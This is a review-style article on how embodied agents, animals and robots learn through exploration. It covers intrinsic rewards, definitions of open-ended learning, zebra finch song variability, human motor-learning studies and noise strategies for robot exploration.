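# Exploration, Novelty and Surprise in the Open-Ended Learning of Embodied Agents

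## Background: how an embodied agent learns from its own experience

An embodied agent is an animal, a robot or a simulated body that senses its surroundings and acts on them, which changes what it senses next. It learns from the results, both when it repeats actions that already work and when it explores by trying things whose outcome it cannot yet predict. Since about 1950, psychologists have asked why animals and people explore when there is no food or other reward to gain, and since about 1990, computer scientists have built similar tendencies into learning machines. Much of this work uses two quantities, novelty and surprise. Novelty is how much something differs from what the agent has met before, and surprise is how much an observation differs from what the agent expected.

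### The loop of sensing and acting

A robot arm stands at a table that holds a wooden block, a rubber ball, a sponge and a closed tin. Its programmers have given it no information about these objects. A camera and the sensors in its joints supply an observation. The policy, the rule an agent uses to choose actions from what it senses and remembers, turns that observation into a motor command, such as a push against the ball. The ball rolls off the table. The camera supplies the next observation, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy based on what happened, and the loop starts again, now with the ball on the floor.

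Many agents also have a world model, a learned model that predicts what the agent will sense after an action. Before the push, the model might have predicted that the ball would slide five centimetres, as the block did earlier. The agent then uses the error to correct the model. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 of an organism carrying a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and trying out alternatives there before acting. Similarly, a robot with a decent model can simulate a hundred pushes in software and carry out the best one. An agent can also measure surprise by comparing what it senses with what the model predicted.

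Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that treats this loop as a problem of collecting reward, a number that scores each step. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, writes the quantity that the agent tries to make as large as possible as

J(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r_t ]

Here π is the policy, r_t is the reward at step t, E is the average over everything that might happen under that policy, and γ is a discount factor, above 0 and at most 1. Values of γ below 1 make later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds only 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Learning is hard when the reward is nearly always zero. If the arm is rewarded only when the block is inside the tin and the lid is back on, random movement may never produce a first success, and until it does, the agent can't tell from the rewards which movements were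 better than others.

### Why the policy decides what there is to learn from

The arm's policy determines what the arm can learn from, because every record in its memory comes from an action the policy chose. A program that learns to sort photographs from a fixed collection, by contrast, gets the same photographs whatever it has learned so far. If the arm's policy settles early on pushing the block to the left, the memory fills with records of the block sliding left. After ten thousand such trials the tin is still shut, and ten thousand more would teach the arm nothing about it.

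*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) separates the effect of choosing data from the effect of receiving it. Its experiment follows a 1963 study by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein, who coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled the movement. Only the animal that moved itself developed adequate vision. In the software version, two copies of a learning program trained on identical data from Atari video games, in the same order, but only the active copy chose the actions. Across 57 games, the passive copy generally failed to learn well from the same data that worked for the active copy. On average, the two copies ended up preferring different actions in more than three quarters of the situations they met.

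Ostrovski and colleagues favour an explanation based on actions that rarely appear in the data. A neural network still assigns values to these actions, and sometimes the values are far too high. An active learner that overrates an action will eventually try it, get a poor result and lower the estimate. The passive learner overrates different actions from the ones its twin tries, so its errors are never corrected. When 10 to 20 per cent of the passive learner's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and with half it disappeared.

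The experiments used video games with a handful of possible moves, and the failure occurred mainly in deep neural networks. Simpler learners that keep a separate, exact entry for every situation can learn without generating their own data if the fixed data cover enough. Coverage also mattered for the networks, since the passive copy came closer to matching the active one when the active one acted more randomly. The result shows that a large amount of experience from a competent agent can still lack the mistakes a particular learner needs to see, but not that learners must always act for themselves.

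In *Active Learning and Intrinsically Motivated Exploration in Robots*, Lopes and Oudeyer (2010) give two reasons not to let a robot try everything. The space of possible movements and their effects is much too large to learn in a lifetime, and exploration without constraints is slow at best and sometimes dangerous. A rough count supports the first reason. An arm with seven joints and ten positions per joint has ten million postures, which would take 116 days to visit at one per second. There are about a hundred trillion movements from one posture to another, which would take some three million years to try at the same rate, even with no objects on the table.

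The agent therefore has to divide its time between exploring and exploiting, which means taking the action that looks best given what it already knows. Suppose the arm already earns 1 point per trial by dropping the block in a tray. There is a one in five chance that the tin would earn 3 points per trial, and finding out takes five trials that earn nothing. With n trials left, sticking to the block earns n points, while testing the tin first and then using whichever object earns more yields 1.4 × (n − 5) points on average. Testing is the better choice if at least 18 trials remain. An agent should therefore mostly exploit near the end of its working life, but can spend a lot of time on apparently useless exploration when it has years left.

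### Rewards from outside and from within

That sum was easy because the odds were given. The arm has no such odds for a real tin, and a common remedy is to pay it for finding out. An extrinsic reward is a reward for achieving a task set from outside; *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares it to goals set by a supervisor or employer. An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes from its own experience, such as how new or unexpected an observation is. The usual way to use both is to add them:

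r = r_ext + β r_int

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives this form, in which the coefficient β sets the weight of the intrinsic reward. Suppose the block in the tray brings an extrinsic reward of 1 and, because it is familiar, no intrinsic reward. Opening the tin for the first time brings no extrinsic reward and an intrinsic reward of 0.8. With β = 0.5, the total reward for opening the tin is 0.4, so the arm does better to stay with the block. With β = 2, the total is 1.6, so the arm does better to open the tin. After a few dozen openings, the intrinsic reward might fall to 0.1. The total for the tin would then be 0.2 with β still at 2, and the arm would do better to go back to the block.

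The formula does not determine the value of β. According to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers typically fix it in advance and tune it by hand, although its value can strongly affect learning and the best value may differ between tasks and between stages of training. One option is to shrink β over time. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the added term changes the problem the agent is solving, so if the term never fades, the final policy may perform worse on the task than the best possible policy.

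A robot can generate its own reward. In the standard diagram of reinforcement learning, a critic in the environment supplies the reward. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the "agent" in this diagram is only the part of an animal or robot that learns from reward. The rest of the animal or robot, including its memory and world model, counts as environment. The critic can therefore be inside the robot, much as the neurons that signal reward are inside an animal's head. The learning algorithm handles rewards from inside and outside the robot in the same way.

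But a reward from inside the machine can still be extrinsic. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan use the example of a child doing homework. A child who works to escape punishment has an external and extrinsic motive. One who works because it may lead to a dream job has an internal motive, but it is still extrinsic because the homework serves another goal. Only a child who enjoys the problems themselves has an intrinsic motive. For machines, Oudeyer and Kaplan propose that an intrinsic measure compares pieces of information without regard to what they stand for. By this definition, a reward for unexpected readings from any sensor is intrinsic, while a reward for a full battery is not, because someone had to decide that the battery reading matters.

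Belikov instead counts a reward as intrinsic if the agent can compute it from what it observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden facts about the environment. A battery reward might well qualify under that definition. Barto doubts that a sharp formal boundary exists. The dispute makes no difference for most rewards in this field, since novelty and surprise are intrinsic under either definition.

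### What makes learning open-ended

Open-ended learning is learning that keeps producing new skills or knowledge without a fixed final task. *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024) describes open-ended learning in robots in nearly the same way. Learning to take the lid off the tin is not open-ended, even if it takes the arm a million attempts, because it is a single task and the arm has nothing left to learn from it once it succeeds every time. Running for a long time does not make learning open-ended either. An arm that sorts the same blocks for ten years may learn nothing new after the first week.

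An agent can keep changing forever without being open-ended. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) point out that an agent can count as a continual learner under one formal definition by switching forever among a finite set of policies, without producing anything new. They also distinguish open-ended learning from lifelong learning, which is mainly concerned with keeping old skills while acquiring new ones. Under their own definition, a process is open-ended for an observer if, at any moment, it will later produce something that observer considers new. Strictly, this requires infinitely many different things, which no robot with a finite life can produce. Sigaud and colleagues admit that the definition also includes trivial cases, such as a machine that sets itself the goal of counting to ever higher numbers, which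 would satisfy an undemanding observer.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, tighten the definition by requiring the products to be learnable as well as novel. They are novel if, however much the observer has learned, something harder to predict is still to come. They are learnable if seeing more of the past makes what comes later easier to predict. The definition allows for degrees. AdA, an agent that practised in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, showed new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended over that month. They also count the Go program AlphaGo, whose successive strategies kept surprising experts who could learn from them. AlphaGo would not qualify under the robotics definition, because it had one assigned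 task throughout.

In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) point out that behaviour can keep being new and learnable without getting any better. Their alternative definition uses the bit-equivalent of an average reward, which is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to choose actions that earn that reward. Under this definition, an environment is open-ended if some agent can keep improving in it so that the bit-equivalent of its rewards grows in proportion to time.

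Suppose the arm could make only eight pre-programmed pushes and the table returned to its starting state after each one. Naming the best push takes at most three bits, since 2^3 = 8, so the arm can gain at most three bits of useful information, however long it runs and however varied the results look. The proofs cover only problems that reset like this, known as bandits. When a real arm knocks the ball off the table, its next push starts from a different situation, and nobody has yet extended the theorem to such cases. It is still reasonable to require that new experience eventually enable the agent to do more.

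### A short history

In the first half of the twentieth century, the dominant theory of motivation held that animals act to reduce bodily deficits such as hunger. This theory struggled to explain why monkeys worked at mechanical puzzles for no reward. The term "intrinsic motivation" first appeared in 1950 to describe this behaviour, according to Baldassarre, Stafford and colleagues (2014) in *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots*. Daniel Berlyne then tied curiosity to properties that depend on comparison, such as novelty, surprisingness and complexity, and thought that an intermediate level of novelty was the most rewarding. Robert White emphasized action instead, arguing in a 1959 paper that people have a basic drive towards competence, that is, towards having effects on the world.

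Researchers began applying the idea to learning machines around 1990. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) defined curiosity as the desire to improve a world model. He built a controller whose reward was the external reward plus the change in the reliability of the model's predictions. This reward is the combined formula with β = 1. He also saw that rewarding prediction error alone would keep a controller at whatever is inherently unpredictable, a weakness now called the noisy-TV problem.

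In the 2000s, researchers in developmental robotics modeled robot learning on child development. Juyang Weng and colleagues called for robots that would keep learning tasks unknown to their programmers, and other groups turned psychologists' theories of curiosity and competence into rewards that a robot could compute. From about 2016, researchers combined such rewards with deep neural networks, which could estimate novelty and prediction error directly from images. Most of this early work used video games.

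Current research again focuses on the world model. Keller and colleagues use intrinsic rewards to gather experience for DreamerV3, which learns a world model and then trains inside it. They judge each reward by how useful the resulting model is for tasks the agent receives only afterwards.

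## Why variable movement helps learning, and when it does not

An arm that only ever pushes its block to the left learns nothing about other pushes. In trial-and-error learning, an agent does something slightly different on each attempt (variation), then more often repeats the variants that turned out well (selection). The differences in what an agent does from one occasion to the next are called behavioural variability. Every learner has some, because no person or animal can repeat a movement exactly. It is less clear whether more variability speeds up learning, because the variation that helps an agent find better movements also disrupts good ones.

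### Variation and selection in a small example

Suppose the block is heavier on one side, so it slides straight only if the arm pushes it 3 centimetres to the right of its centre. Let a be the position of the push, in centimetres to the right of the centre. The reward is

R(a) = −(a − 3)²

A perfect push scores 0 and every other push scores less. The arm does not have this formula and only receives the score. At first it aims at the centre, so a = 0. Without variation it scores −9 on every push, and these identical scores don't show whether it should aim further right or left.

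Now the arm adds a random perturbation ε to each push. A push 1 centimetre to the right of its aim scores −4, and a push 1 centimetre to the left scores −16. The arm multiplies each score by its perturbation, which gives −4 for the push to the right and +16 for the push to the left. The average, +6, is positive, so the arm should shift its aim to the right.

The same method works for Gaussian perturbations, which follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ²:

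R = −(ε − 3)² = −9 + 6ε − ε²

E[Rε] = −9 E[ε] + 6 E[ε²] − E[ε³] = 6σ²

The first and last terms average to zero because perturbations to the left and right cancel out. The average learning signal is therefore 6σ², which is zero without variation. But variation also lowers the average reward, which is −9 − σ². Raising the standard deviation σ from 1 to 2 increases the signal from 6 to 24 and lowers the average reward from −10 to −13.

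When the arm's aim has moved from 0 to μ, the signal becomes 2(3 − μ)σ². The signal shrinks to zero as μ approaches 3, but the variation still adds σ² to the average squared error, so an arm that will never need to change its aim again should stop varying it.

The signal is correct only on average. All the scores here are negative, so every push to the right gives a negative product, and about half of all products point the wrong way. The arm can do much better by subtracting its average score from each new score. With σ = 1, the average is −10, and more than nine in ten products then point the correct way.

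Variation also helps only if it affects the reward. If the arm raises and lowers its elbow at random without affecting the block, the average product of the reward and the elbow's perturbation is zero, however much the elbow moves.

Some tasks provide more than a score. If the camera shows how far left the block veered, the arm can correct its aim after one push, without any variation. Researchers call this error-based learning, as opposed to reward-based learning, which uses only a score. The argument that learning is impossible without variation applies only to reward-based learning, and this limit matters for much of the evidence from people.

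### A brain area that makes song vary

A young male zebra finch memorizes the song of an adult and then practises for weeks until his own song resembles it. While he is practising, his song varies a great deal from one rendition to the next. In *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit*, Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee (2005) tested whether a brain area called LMAN causes this variation. LMAN is the output of a loop through the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and sends signals to the motor area that controls the singing muscles.

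The researchers injected LMAN in seven young birds with a toxin that temporarily stops nerve cells from firing. The birds usually began to sing again within 30 to 90 minutes, and their songs had become far more repetitive. The researchers scored how much each of 25 syllables from six of the birds varied between renditions. Every syllable became less variable after the injection, and the average score fell by 0.20 from 0.46. The young birds' songs now varied less than those of adult males singing alone. The variability returned by the following day.

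Several checks tied the effect to LMAN. A drug that wears off sooner made the songs repetitive for a shorter time. Injecting the toxin into a neighbouring area had no significant effect. Recordings also showed that LMAN cells fired in a different pattern each time a bird sang the same song. The patterns from two renditions had an average correlation of about 0.05, compared with 0.90 in the motor neurons of adult birds.

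The young birds' motor system produced a regular song within about an hour of losing its input from LMAN, so its immaturity cannot explain most of their variability. The brain therefore produces much of this variability through a dedicated circuit. Ölveczky and colleagues leave open whether LMAN supplies the random variation itself or controls randomness that arises in the motor area.

The experiment did not measure whether birds learn less while LMAN is silent. In older experiments, young birds with permanent damage to LMAN developed an impoverished song that stopped changing too early. This would be expected if learning needs variation, but the damage also changes connections in the motor area within days, so the loss of variation may be only part of the cause.

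Later work showed that the circuit can raise variability as well as lower it. In *Bidirectional scaling of vocal variability by an avian cortico‐basal ganglia circuit*, Heston, Simon and colleagues (2018) used viruses to give neurons in adult finches an artificial receptor that let a drug either excite or inhibit them. Exciting LMAN made the song more variable, and inhibiting it made the song less variable. The effects were reversed in Area X, a part of the same loop in the basal ganglia.

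### Do people who vary more learn faster?

Most human studies compare people who naturally vary more with people who vary less, because researchers cannot use a toxin to silence a brain area in healthy people. In the best-known of these studies, Wu and colleagues (2014) asked 20 people to make quick 20-centimetre reaches along a slightly curved line on a screen, without seeing their hand. The participants first made 250 reaches without any score for the shape of their path. They then received a score between 0 and 1000 for each reach and tried to raise it.

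The score depended on how closely the path matched a hidden curve unrelated to the line on the screen. Wu and colleagues defined this curve as a fixed sideways deviation from each person's own average path, so everyone started equally far from it. Half the group had to deviate in one direction and half in the other, so a general tendency to drift to one side could not explain the results.

Task-relevant variability is how much a person's movements vary in the way that affects the reward. Here it was how much their paths differed along the hidden curve before scoring began. People with more of it learned faster over the first 125 scored reaches (r = 0.75). The correlation was still 0.61 without the most variable person, who was also the fastest learner.

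Total variability was also correlated with faster learning, though less strongly (r = 0.43), and people with more total variability tended to have more task-relevant variability. To separate the two, Wu and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 29 people had the original hidden curve and 32 had a new one, along which natural reaches vary much less. The second group learned more slowly. In an analysis of both groups together, task-relevant variability explained 37 per cent of the differences in learning that total variability left unexplained (partial R² = 0.37). Total variability explained only 1.7 per cent of what task-relevant variability left unexplained. The result fits the example of the arm, which learned nothing about the block by moving its elbow at random.

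A third experiment used error-based learning. A robotic handle pushed the hand sideways with a force that increased with the hand's speed, and 40 people had to learn to reach straight despite this push. They could feel and see their errors, so they did not need to search at random. Even so, people whose own sideways force had already varied with speed before the training learned faster in the first ten trials (r = 0.46). The advantage was greatest at about the eighth trial and then faded.

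In a final experiment, people practised against one type of force in many short blocks. The component of their natural variability that matched the force grew by about 80 per cent, and they also learned more from a single trial with that force. Wu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the motor system adjusts its variability to improve learning, but the practice could have caused each change separately.

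### Why more variability can go with slower learning

He, Liang and colleagues (2016), in *The Statistical Determinants of the Speed of Motor Learning*, argue that no general relation should exist in error-based learning, because variability has several sources that affect learning in different ways. Their argument uses the Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate from noisy measurements. After each movement, the learner corrects its estimate by a fraction K of the error it observed:

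new estimate = old estimate + K × error

The best value of K depends on where the errors come from. If the learner's senses are unreliable, much of each error is a false reading, so the learner should make only a small correction. If the body or the world is changing from trial to trial, the errors are informative and the correction should be large.

A simple version of the filter, with one quantity to track, has

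K = P / (P + R)

Here P is the variance of the learner's prediction, R is the variance of the sensory noise rather than a reward, and P + R is the variance of the errors. Suppose the sensory noise has a variance of 1 and the true state changes with a variance of 0.5 per trial. After many trials P settles at 1, so K is 0.5 and the variance of the errors is 2. If the variance of the sensory noise rises to 6, the variance of the errors rises to 8 and K falls to 0.25. If instead the variance of the changes in the true state rises to about 6.1, the variance of the errors also rises to 8, but K rises to 0.875. An observer who measured only variability could not tell these last two learners apart, although one learns more than three times as fast as the other.

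He et al. used a fuller model with a fast and a slow learning process and found further combinations. For instance, a larger contribution from the fast process made the simulated learner more variable but slower to adapt to a lasting change. They then ran four experiments with 20 people each. Each participant did a task under two conditions, one of which made their movements more variable. The researchers occasionally shifted the visual feedback and measured what share of the shift participants corrected on the next trial.

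| More variable condition, compared with the less variable one | Standard deviation | Share corrected | Learning in the more variable condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching towards 150° rather than 10° | 4.0 vs 2.7 mm | 7.2% vs 11.3% | Slower |
| Reaching 150 mm rather than 75 mm | 3.1 vs 1.9 mm | 10.0% vs 7.1% | Faster |
| Feedback shifted along the reach rather than across it | 4.6 vs 1.4 mm | 22.0% vs 19.7% | No significant difference |
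| Pressing with 4 newtons rather than 2 | 0.43 vs 0.27 N | 41.8% vs 33.5% | No significant difference |

Sensory uncertainty could account for the first two results. In a separate test by the same laboratory, people were worse at judging the position of a cursor near the 150° target, which would give them reason to trust the shifted feedback less. Earlier research found that people sense their hand's position less precisely on longer reaches, so they may rely more on what they see. This second explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

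He and colleagues also pooled data from 132 people in five earlier studies. The correlation between variability before training and the speed of learning was −0.058, which is practically zero. With that many people, they would have had a 95 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.17 or more.

This is strong evidence against a general rule that more variable people adapt faster, but weaker evidence against the particular findings of Wu and colleagues. The pooled studies all concerned error-based learning, so they have no bearing on the task with the hidden curve. They also used cruder measures. For the sideways forces, for example, He and colleagues took the largest deviation of the hand on each reach, while Wu and colleagues had isolated the part of the force that matched the task. Learning speed in the pooled studies came from a curve fitted to as many as 240 trials, which could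 miss an advantage that fades after the first ten.

### A larger test

A much larger data set has since given similar results. Henriques, Gastrock and ’t Hart (2026), in *Precision of reaches and proprioception in motor control and adaptation*, analysed data from 270 people, some of them aged 54 to 84. An earlier poster by Henriques and ’t Hart (2023), *Proprioceptive precision in reach performance and adaptation*, describes the tasks for what appears to be the same group. Participants first reached for targets with and without a cursor showing their hand's position. They also estimated where their unseen hand was after either they or a robot had moved it. Then they adapted to a cursor that moved at an angle to their real movement.

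How much people's reaches varied beforehand did not predict how well they learned. Once the cursor is gone, people make errors called aftereffects because they are still correcting for the rotation. The only notable relation was a modest one between these aftereffects and how precisely people could locate their unseen hand, which is a property of their senses more than of their movements.

The test of learning speed included fewer people than the headline number. In the poster there were 99, and variability explained essentially none of the differences in how fast they learned. Still, that should have been enough people to detect a correlation as large as the one Wu and colleagues found with the sideways forces, if it held for rotated cursors too. He and colleagues had calculated that 34 people would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. But learning a rotated cursor is again error-based,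 and the researchers measured how much the reaches varied overall.

The type of task seems to matter even within a single study. *Reinforcement drives within- not between-trial motor adaptation* compared a reaching task with one modelled on curling. Variability over the first five trials was strongly related to the learning rate in the curling task (r = 0.81) but not significantly in the reaching task (r = 0.21). Part of the curling correlation reflects learning itself, since someone who improves quickly also produces varied movements. After a correction for early improvement, it was still 0.64. Wu and colleagues had avoided this problem by measuring variability before training began.

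### Correlation and cause

Even a strong correlation across people between variability and learning would not show that variability made them learn faster. In *The online and offline effects of changing movement timing variability during training* (2022), Friedman, Amiaz and Korman point out that beginners who perform badly tend to be variable and also have more room to improve. Suppose one person starts with an average error of 5 centimetres and another with 2, and both end at 1. The first has improved by 4 centimetres and the second by 1, although they finish equally good at the task. If the first was also more variable at the start, variability will appear to predict learning.

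This objection does not apply to the hidden-curve result, because everyone in that experiment started at the same distance from the curve. But the result could have another cause, such as attentiveness or ambition, which might lead a person both to try more variants and to make better use of the score. To find out whether variability itself improves learning, an experiment has to change how much people vary their movements.

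Friedman and colleagues did this with a sequence of five finger movements, in which people touched their thumb with one finger after another. Three groups of 19 people practised the sequence 160 times. One group followed a random rhythm of beeps, another followed a steady rhythm, and the third heard a single beep and then performed the sequence at their own pace. As intended, timing during practice varied most in the random-rhythm group, but that group did not improve the most. It gained 5.7 correct sequences per half minute, compared with 4.6 for the steady-rhythm group and 6.8 for the self-paced group. Only the difference between the steady-rhythm and self-paced groups was statistically significant.

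More variation during practice was therefore no better than letting people set their own timing. However, participants got no feedback on their performance, so they had little information for selecting better timings. Following an unpredictable rhythm also took effort. People in that group took 0.78 seconds to start moving after the last beep, compared with 0.28 seconds for those who set their own pace. The result is evidence against imposing variation on learners, but it does not rule out that variation helps learners who produce it themselves and can see the results.

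Other experiments have produced conflicting results about which dimension of movement matters. Friedman and colleagues describe a reaching study by Singh and colleagues in which learning was related to variability that had no effect on the task, and only weakly to variability that did. They also describe a study by Cardis and colleagues in which people used both hands to slide a virtual puck towards a target. Added variability led players to explore more solutions, but they retained less of what they had learned, and the amount of variability mattered more than whether it affected the result. These findings seem to conflict with those of Wu and colleagues. This may be because many combinations of movements solve these tasks equally well, so variation that leaves the score unchanged might still lead to a solution that is easier to repeat.

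### Exploration, noise and growing skill

Variation is much more useful if the learner can connect it to the result. Models of reward-based movement learning usually split variability into exploration, which the learner can take into account when it adjusts its next movement, and motor noise, which it cannot. In the arm example, suppose the push is μ + ε + m, where ε is the deliberate perturbation and m is an independent motor error that the arm does not register. The learning signal is still 2(3 − μ)σ², where σ² is the variance of ε alone, because the arm can only multiply the score by the perturbation it recorded. The motor noise lowers the average reward by the variance of m. If ε has a variance of 1 and m a variance of 4, an arm that aims at 0 gets a signal of 6 and an average reward of −14. Without the motor noise, it would get the same signal and an average reward of −10.

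Children's learning fits this distinction. *Age-dependent predictors of effective reinforcement motor learning across childhood* tested 385 people, from three-year-olds to adults, in an online game. Participants moved a cartoon penguin across a scene, and where it ended up determined how likely they were to see a short animation as a reward. Children between three and eight learned incompletely or not at all, and learning gradually reached the adult level by adolescence. According to a model fitted to each participant, learning improved with age because older participants explored more after a failure and had less motor noise. Both changes help learning, but a measure of total variability would not have separated them.

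More learning can come with less variability. *Punishment leads to greater sensorimotor learning but less movement variability* (Roth et al., 2024) reports both effects from a comparison of punishment with reward.

Variable movement is also more useful early in learning, when the intended action is far from the best one and the learning signal is large. This is why some robots start with random movements, known as motor babbling. As skill grows, the signal shrinks, but variation still makes performance worse. Zebra finches' songs become less variable as they learn. To find out why, Garst-Orozco, Babadi and Ölveczky (2014), in *A neural circuit mechanism for regulating vocal variability during song learning*, studied brain slices from birds of three ages. They stimulated the nerve fibres that lead into the motor area and measured the currents this produced in its cells.

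Inputs from LMAN, the source of variation, were about as strong in adults as in young birds, but inputs from HVC, the area that controls the timing of the song, changed. The typical current from a single HVC fibre rose from 22.5 picoamperes at about six weeks of age to 59.8 in adults. The estimated number of such fibres per cell in the slices increased from 19 to 26 and then fell to 11, so the adult song depends on fewer but stronger connections. In a computer model of the circuit, strengthening and thinning out the connections in this way made the output less sensitive to random input. A bird can therefore become more precise without losing the circuit that makes its song vary.

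Adult males still use that circuit. A male's song varies more when he sings alone than when he sings to a female, and the switch is immediate. Heston and colleagues played recordings to females and found that females can hear the kind of changes in song quality that altered brain activity produces. An unusual rendition might therefore put a male at a disadvantage during courtship, but it does him little harm when he is practising alone.

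## How robots generate varied behaviour

Robots have no equivalent of the brain circuit that varies a zebra finch's song, so their programmers have to supply the variation. The simplest way is to add a random number to every motor command. More structured methods make each random change last longer, let the robot's body shape the movement, or pick a random outcome for the robot to aim at. The choice matters because an arm can twitch in many different ways without ever touching an object.

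### Independent noise on each action

Researchers call a random perturbation of a robot's commands action noise. In its usual form, the command at step t is

a_t = μ(s_t) + σε_t

Here μ(s_t) is the command that the policy gives in state s_t, ε_t is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the perturbation. Standard algorithms draw a new ε_t at every step, independently of earlier ones. Engineers call this kind of noise white noise. In the lopsided block example, one perturbation shifted a whole push, but a real push might last 100 steps, each with its own perturbation, and these mostly cancel out.

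Suppose each step moves the gripper sideways by σε_t, with ε_t drawn independently each time. The variances add up, so after T steps the variance is Tσ² and the typical distance is √T × σ, which is 10σ after 100 steps. If the arm instead drew one perturbation and held it for all 100 steps, the typical distance would be 100σ. With σ at 1 millimetre, the typical distance is 1 centimetre with independent noise and 10 centimetres with a held perturbation. If the tin stands 8 centimetres to the right, an arm that holds its perturbation gets that far in about one attempt in five. With independent noise, getting that far would take a deviation of eight standard deviations, which practically never happens.

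The same cancellation happens across muscles. *DEP-RL* (Schumacher, Haeufle and colleagues, 2022) points out that animals have many more muscles than joints. Suppose n muscles share the work of moving one joint, each supplying at most 1/n of the total force. If each gets independent noise, the variance of the total force is 1/n of what a single strong muscle would produce. With 600 muscles, roughly the number in the human body, the typical random force falls to about 4 per cent of the single muscle's. Increasing the noise helps only until the muscles reach their maximum force. Muscles also respond slowly, so a brief twitch may hardly move the joint.

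### Noise that persists over time

Drifting noise covers the range between a fresh perturbation at every step and a single one held throughout. If each perturbation has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, and the correlation falls by the same factor with every further step, the gripper's typical distance over 100 steps is about 41σ.

Researchers often describe such noise by its colour. The strength of the fluctuations at frequency f is proportional to f^(−β), so a larger β means more slow drift and less fast jitter. White noise has β = 0, pink noise has β = 1 and red noise has β = 2. *Pink Noise Is All You Need* (Eberhard, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2023) found that pink noise outperformed white noise across a wide range of simulated control tasks, and recommended it as the default.

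López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to... Red?*, tested this advice on robotic manipulation. They first drove a simulated Fetch arm with noise alone for 50 steps at a time and measured how far the gripper got from its starting position. Then they trained the arm to reach, push, and pick up and place objects, and a simulated hand to rotate a block. They trained 30 times with each of 50 exploration strategies on each of the four tasks, for a total of 6,000 runs.

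| Noise | Farthest distance, noise only | Jerk during training, all four tasks (white = 1) | Average success during training, reaching task |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 24.5 cm | 1 | 0.55 |
| Pink | 47.0 cm | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Red | 61.4 cm | 0.32 | 0.66 |

Jerk here measures how abruptly the commands change from one step to the next. Abrupt changes make real hardware vibrate and wear out, so smoother movement might be reason enough to prefer red noise. However, López and Cruz measured jerk only on simulated commands.

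The benefit for learning was much less consistent. Persistent noise clearly helped with reaching, where the arm has to cover distance. It made little difference to pushing or to the hand's task, and 15 of the 48 kinds of persistent noise slowed learning to pick up and place a block. López and Cruz suggest that persistent noise keeps the gripper open or closed for long periods, which makes it harder to discover a grasp. By the end of training, no strategy had a significantly higher success rate than white noise.

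Noise can also persist too long. In *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL*, López, Ernst and colleagues (2026) simulated points drifting around a square for 10,000 steps. The points stayed near the centre with white noise and got stuck at the edges with red noise. The best noise colour for covering a space therefore depends on the size of the space and the time available. This may be why red noise did well in the manipulation tasks, which lasted only 50 or 100 steps, but had one of the worst average scores in the paper's 12 simulated environments.

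The timing of noise also affects success. In a task with a choice of corridors, *Latent Telepathy* (2026) reports a success rate of 0.51 when persistent sideways noise was limited to the first 40 of 600 steps, while the choice was still open, and 0.10 when the noise lasted throughout.

Infants' movements are persistent too. López and colleagues analysed videos of four infants moving freely on their backs, and found that β rose from about 0.69 at 8 weeks of age to 0.88 at 30 weeks. They then trained simulated agents with noise whose β rose in a similar way. This noise had the best average score of the seven kinds they compared, but the advantage was small. It beat white noise in 56 per cent of paired runs, where chance would give 50, and came first in only one of 24 combinations of algorithm and environment.

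### Motor babbling

Action noise varies what a policy already does. In motor babbling, the robot has no task and issues random commands to find out what they do. *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* (Jacquey, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that happens to touch a bell, hears the sound, repeats the movement and gradually works out which part of the movement rang the bell.

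Infants similarly narrow down which of their movements cause an effect. In experiments that Jacquey and colleagues review, researchers connected one of an infant's arms to a mobile with a ribbon, so that moving the arm moved the mobile. Two-month-olds responded by moving all four limbs more, three-month-olds by moving both arms more, and four-month-olds by moving only the connected arm more.

The drawback of ordinary babbling is that it needs a large number of random trials to cover the space, which is why *A neural network-based exploratory learning and motor planning system for co-robots* describes it as passive. The paper's system replaces the usual random numbers with a sequence designed to spread evenly, to avoid accidental clusters and gaps. But an arm still has far too many postures for the system to try them all.

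In *A psychology based approach for longitudinal development in cognitive robotics*, Law, Shaw and colleagues (2014) made babbling practical by limiting what could move and adding a simple novelty rule. They used 15 joints of an iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. Every new event, such as an object in a new place or a touch on the hand, received a high excitation value, which declined with time and repetition. The robot attended to whatever had the highest value and started to babble. If a movement seemed to make the event happen again, the robot repeated it, and if the effect recurred, the robot stored the connection between the movement and the event.

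At first the robot could move only its eyes. Its neck, arms and torso became movable as its control of the earlier parts passed set thresholds. The robot began moving its head to look at things after 20 minutes, used vision to reach for objects after 60, and stacked one object on another after 210. The experiment ended at 230 minutes. Law and colleagues ran the earliest arm practice in simulation to avoid damaging the robot.

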